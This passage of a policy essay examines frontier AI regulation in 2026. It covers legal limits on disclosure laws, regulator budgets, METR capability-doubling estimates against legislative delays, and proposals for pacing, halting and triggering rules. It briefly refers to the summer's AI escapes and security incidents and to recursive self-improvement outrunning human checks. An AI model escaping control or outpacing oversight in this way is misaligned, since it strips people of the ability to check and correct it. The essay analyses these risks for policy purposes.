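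Still, a company may propose whatever it likes, and Congress has not enacted the blueprint. Khan's remedies would help whatever OpenAI's motives are. They would require developers to file an unredacted report with a regulator, and officials to consult the public and give reasons before changing a standard. CAISI needs the companies' technical help, so disclosing that help is more realistic than refusing it.

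### Free speech and antitrust law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power both to silence companies and to make them speak. Courts usually allow laws that make sellers disclose plain facts about their products, but they are much more suspicious of laws that make companies state a position on a disputed question. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and misinformation.

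xAI is now asking the same court to block a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A lower court refused. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state is defending the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in informing the public.

This matters for frontier AI laws because they rely heavily on disclosure. A duty to report the theft of a model's weights would probably survive a legal challenge because it concerns a fact, but a duty to publish how much catastrophic risk a company finds acceptable is more vulnerable because it looks like a demand for an opinion. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by asking for test results and dates where possible, and by having developers send their judgments to a regulator instead of publishing them, though the public would then learn less.

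Antitrust law limits what companies can do together without a statute. Anthropic's revised policy suggests that each developer would slow down only if its rivals did. An agreement could solve this problem, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks.

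The suit is so far only an accusation, and public statements in favour of slowing down are very different from a secret deal. Sharing test methods or warnings about security flaws is also much less risky than agreeing on release dates. But company lawyers tend to be cautious, and a suit like this gives them a reason to keep engineers from different companies apart. A law requiring every developer to wait would remove most of the antitrust risk, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Antitrust law therefore makes a voluntary pause harder and strengthens the case for a compulsory one.

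### Offices too small for their duties

The AI super PACs spent nearly eight times CAISI's annual budget in one election season. The board that oversees American financial auditors, even after deep cuts, has about 36 times as much money as CAISI.

The EU AI Office is larger, but it has more to do. The Commission said in 2025 that the office employed more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only some of them supervise models, because the office also supports research and helps companies adopt AI. Its new enforcement powers are of little use unless staff have time to read the documents and prepare cases.

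Underfunding is an easy way to weaken a rule because few voters notice it. A legislator can vote for a popular safety law and later vote for a budget that leaves nobody to enforce it. But underfunding doesn't prove bad intentions, since even offices that nobody opposes are often short of money, and governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries. A levy on frontier developers would solve part of the problem. If about five of them each paid $5 million a year, CAISI's budget would more than triple.

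### The argument from competition with China

American officials and companies often oppose AI rules by arguing that China will overtake the United States. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws and warned that the American lead over China was narrow. When the Justice Department joined the Colorado suit, it said success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation.

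The argument that safety rules help rivals catch up is strongest against rules that slow developers down. If a rival is six months behind, a compulsory three-month review of every model could use up half the lead. The argument is much weaker against disclosure and audits, because a developer with $500 million in revenue can pay for even a fairly deep audit without slowing its research. Some safety rules also protect the lead, since model weights that are well guarded are harder for Chinese spies to steal.

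The administration has also applied the argument inconsistently. It used the argument against a Colorado law on hiring and lending, which had little to do with who builds the strongest model. Yet its June export controls on Anthropic were a heavier burden than anything in the three state frontier laws, so it evidently accepts that some dangers justify restricting an American developer.

### What loosened in 2026

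The summer's escapes and hacks changed what politicians were willing to propose. The sponsors of the bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous models cited the break-in at Hugging Face (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November the Justice Department, which already had a task force to challenge state AI laws, created another to coordinate its own AI cases (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

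In November, advocacy groups also asked a court to stop several of the largest companies from developing their models further (Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026)). Days later, California sued OpenAI over the security incidents, accusing the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

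The shutdown bill and California's suit are direct responses to the incidents, by their authors' own account. The incidents' effect on the FRONTIER Act is less certain. The Hugging Face break-in had just become public when the Act's sponsors introduced the stricter July version, so it probably contributed to the changes, but the sponsors were revising the draft anyway. The incidents have not yet produced a federal law.

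Public opinion favoured regulation before the incidents. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. People vote against data centres for many reasons, including electricity prices, water and noise, so those results are poor evidence of what voters think about safety audits. Politicians can still infer from them that being seen as the AI industry's friend can hurt them politically. Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

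The same elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard, though AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Without Republican help, Democrats can prevent a floor vote on another moratorium, and their committee chairs can summon officials and executives and demand documents, perhaps including the White House's secret testing framework.

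A federal frontier AI law needs support from both parties, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever gets through. The fight over a moratorium on state AI laws gives some reason for optimism, because 17 Republican governors opposed Trump's advisers on it. But defending existing state laws is easier than agreeing on a new federal one. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the June draft. Making the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed may win over some of the civil society groups, but it would take away the uniform national rule that industry wants most.

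## Whether step-by-step building can keep pace with AI

Even a law that passes quickly takes time to start working, and AI models improve in the meantime. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law in early July 2026, and the audit duty begins in January 2028, about 18 months later. If the trend holds, task length will double five times in that period, and the models under audit will complete tasks 32 times as long as the best models could when the governor signed.

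In November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would reach tasks of about 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, by January 2028.

| Process | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's July 2026 models | Almost 4 months | 1 |
| Time the FRONTIER Act allows for writing minimum framework requirements | 180 days | 1.6 |
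| The EU's delay of most high-risk duties | 16 months | 4.4 |
| Illinois's audits, from signature to start | 18 months | 5 |
| The EU's quality management standard, from request to legal force | 41 months | 11 |

### What the doubling time measures

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long a model can work unattended. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. The people who set the human times lacked background knowledge of the projects, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. The trend is therefore little direct evidence of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

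The doubling time looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. With an error of that size, Illinois's five doublings could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.6. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could become 12 or 62.

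However, some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so models crossed that range easily. Beyond it, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of human time. Today's best models are far past that range, so this is more a reason to distrust comparisons with early models than to discount the next five doublings.

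The trend could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speedup.

Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is partly good news for regulators, because it suggests that AI still cannot do all the work of AI researchers, but it also suggests that auditors cannot yet rely on AI to design their tests.

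The comparison also has a more basic limit, because a law need not become 32 times stricter to keep up. A duty to report stolen model weights is as useful after five doublings as before. Tests, thresholds and lists of required safeguards do go out of date, and so can the evidence behind them. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and by November it had needed a harder set. If a law had named the old tasks as its official test, that test would have been outdated within months.

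### Acting early, slowing down or waiting

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty with controlling any new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Pierson argued that early rules become hard to change for a similar reason.

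Gradualists answer that governments should start early with duties that are easy to correct. A disclosure law makes developers produce evidence, gives officials practice in reading it, and creates a group of legislators and experts who can argue for the next law. The research group LawAI argues in an essay on "radical optionality" that governments will need years to build the staff and institutions to govern transformative AI, so they cannot wait until such systems exist.

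But some of the people who built the American laws step by step no longer think laws alone will be fast enough. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois acts wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI is likely to advance faster than governments currently act. As a supplement to legislation, they asked developers to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for slowing down until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capabilities.

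Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved in the same direction. His company backed California's disclosure law in 2025. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted a law with five parts. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, summarises them:

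1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.
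5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. No American state has enacted such a waiting period or given testers the power to block training. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he would keep existing liability for harm. But he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

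Anthropic has adopted a weaker version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it can use the model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei says the wait may get longer. This is an experiment that Anthropic is free to end, and it has already dropped an earlier promise to pause.

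Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants AI development to stop. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 does not remove the danger: "You need to stop the car!" In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per model generation is closer to slowing to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will pass after self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, and the waits would then total 12 weeks.

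Häggström is right that 12 weeks is very little time. The legal wait Amodei proposes would add 12 to 18 months over six generations, about as long as Illinois has allowed before its audits begin. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A wait would help only if testers were ready to examine the new model on the first day and could extend the wait when they found a problem.

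People who want licensing, enforced pacing or a halt worry that weak rules give false comfort. An audited developer sounds safe, even if the audit only checked whether it followed its own document. They also argue that if one failure could be irreversible, governments cannot learn from it and write a better rule. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, who wrote the pacing plan, wants to slow. That is a good reason to keep Amodei from setting the pace, but it does not count against his second proposal, which would let government testers block Anthropic's own models.

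A halt would address an irreversible failure more directly than any disclosure law. Its main weakness is enforcement, because nobody can yet confirm that a company or country has no secret training runs. Enforcing a speed limit would also require the inspectors and chip records needed to check a halt, so supporters of the two could work together for some time before having to settle their disagreement.

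Sceptics of early rules draw the opposite lesson from Collingridge. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that governments should generally let people try new technologies and deal with problems as they appear, unless there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. On this view, lawmakers who regulate AI early are likely to choose the wrong measure and then entrench it. Governor Newsom expressed a milder version of this view when he vetoed SB 1047, and Raposo makes a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act.

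Sceptics also say that rules favour established companies. Khan, who supports regulation, concedes that audits and pre-release tests can act as a toll on start-ups entering the frontier tier. The effect depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays for the audits and tests. The $500 million threshold in the state laws spares small companies the heavier duties, but a lower threshold or a long queue for a compulsory government test could hurt newcomers.

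The sceptics' case is much stronger against fixed technical limits than against reporting duties. It is weakest for catastrophes, because dealing with problems as they appear assumes that people will survive the first catastrophe and be able to respond.

### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

Gradualists can point to successes. Officials who enforced the weak 1906 drug law drafted the bill that became the much stronger law of 1938. Illinois added audits to the frameworks that California and New York already required, only about nine months after California's law passed.

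The steamboat laws are weaker evidence than they look. Congress took 14 years to replace useless inspections with effective ones, and the technical knowledge came from the Franklin Institute's experiments, most of which predated the earlier, weak law. New York City's audits of hiring software are a counterexample. More than two years after the city made the audits compulsory, the state comptroller found that it was barely enforcing the requirement.

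Weak checks can also give false comfort. The certificate for PIP's quality system helped the company keep selling substandard breast implants. Such a check may be worse than none if it discourages customers or officials from looking further.

It is harder to find a case in which a weak rule prevented a strong one. In the two cases below, the stronger rule came first and its opponents removed it. Trump's voluntary review of AI models followed a duty to share test results, and Colorado replaced a duty to guard against discrimination with a duty to notify the public. These cases show that ambitious rules are vulnerable, which gradualists would say supports starting small.

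Weak rules seem to help when they leave behind something lawmakers can use later, such as the drug agency's staff or the developers' written frameworks. A confidential incident report that nobody investigates gives them very little to use. The gradualists have a stronger case that rules can grow than that they can grow quickly. Illinois passed its second step quickly, but its audits will begin 27 months after California's law passed, a period of more than seven doublings.

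### Triggers and delegated rules

Lawmakers can shorten these delays by deciding in advance how a rule will change. With a capability trigger, they write the stronger duty now and it takes effect when a model passes a stated test, so they do not need to win a second vote after the danger appears. Developers already use this idea in their if-then commitments, and the AI Act uses computing power as a simpler trigger.

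A trigger fails when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. Anthropic had this difficulty with its threshold for biological weapons. A law could deal with this by presuming that a model has crossed the threshold unless the developer shows otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better tests, though they would sometimes have to install safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary. The presumption would work less well for loss of control because, as Khan notes, there is no accepted way to measure it.

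Amodei's waiting period applies only to a "significantly" more capable model, so a developer could release a series of small improvements without ever triggering it. Comparing each model with the best one from a year earlier, as well as with the last release, would make that harder.

Delegated rule-making leaves the details to an agency, which can usually change them faster than a legislature can. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for the riskiest models without a new law. The FRONTIER Act would let an American official raise its threshold but not lower it.

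Agencies can be slow too. In 2022 Congress told the US cybersecurity agency to write rules on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Khan found that four years later, or after about 13 doublings, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Congress could avoid such a gap by writing a basic definition into the law, to apply until the agency replaces it.

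An agency that often revises its rules also gives companies more chances to influence it, particularly when they know more about the technology than the agency's staff do. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their final decision. These steps take months, but they let outsiders object and make the rule more likely to survive a court challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so Congress now also has to be more explicit about the powers it gives agencies.

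### Expiry dates, interim rules and emergency powers

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, while a review clause only requires somebody to reconsider it. California's SB 53 has a review clause, under which a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature can ignore the advice, so the clause helps only if legislators choose to act on it.

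A sunset clause gives a legislature a deadline for renewing a law, but a divided legislature may miss it. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005. It renewed them repeatedly until March 2020, when three lapsed because the House and Senate could not agree. If Congress put a sunset on AI safety duties, opponents could end them by blocking a renewal vote. It would be better to put the sunset on the preemption of state law, as the June 2026 draft of the federal bill did. If Congress then failed to act, the states would regain their powers and the federal duties would remain.

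Interim specifications set requirements until a standards committee finishes its work. The Commission has declined to write them for high-risk AI, but it used a similar power over medical devices in 2022 to set common specifications for certain diagnostic tests. For frontier models, an interim specification might require specific biological tests on the exact version a company intends to release.

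An interim rule may become permanent. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began work in 1971 with the power to adopt existing standards quickly, and it took most of its limits on workers' exposure to chemicals from a list published in 1968. In 1989 it tried to update several hundred limits at once, but a court threw out the new ones in 1992, and most of the original limits are still in force. Sceptics are therefore right to fear locking in bad measures. An AI specification should have a short expiry date and a named body responsible for replacing it, even though it might expire before a replacement is ready.

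Standing emergency powers let officials act before any new rule exists. The FRONTIER Act would create such a power for AI, and aviation regulators have long had the power to ground aircraft. But officials may hesitate to use these powers. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the type could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA gave pilots new instructions and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed the following March, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after China and the EU had done so.

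The FAA had the legal power, the staff and a written warning, but it did not act until after a second disaster. An AI official would face the same pressure with worse evidence. A law could require the official to decide within a few days of a serious warning whether a model stays in use, and to give Congress written reasons if it does.
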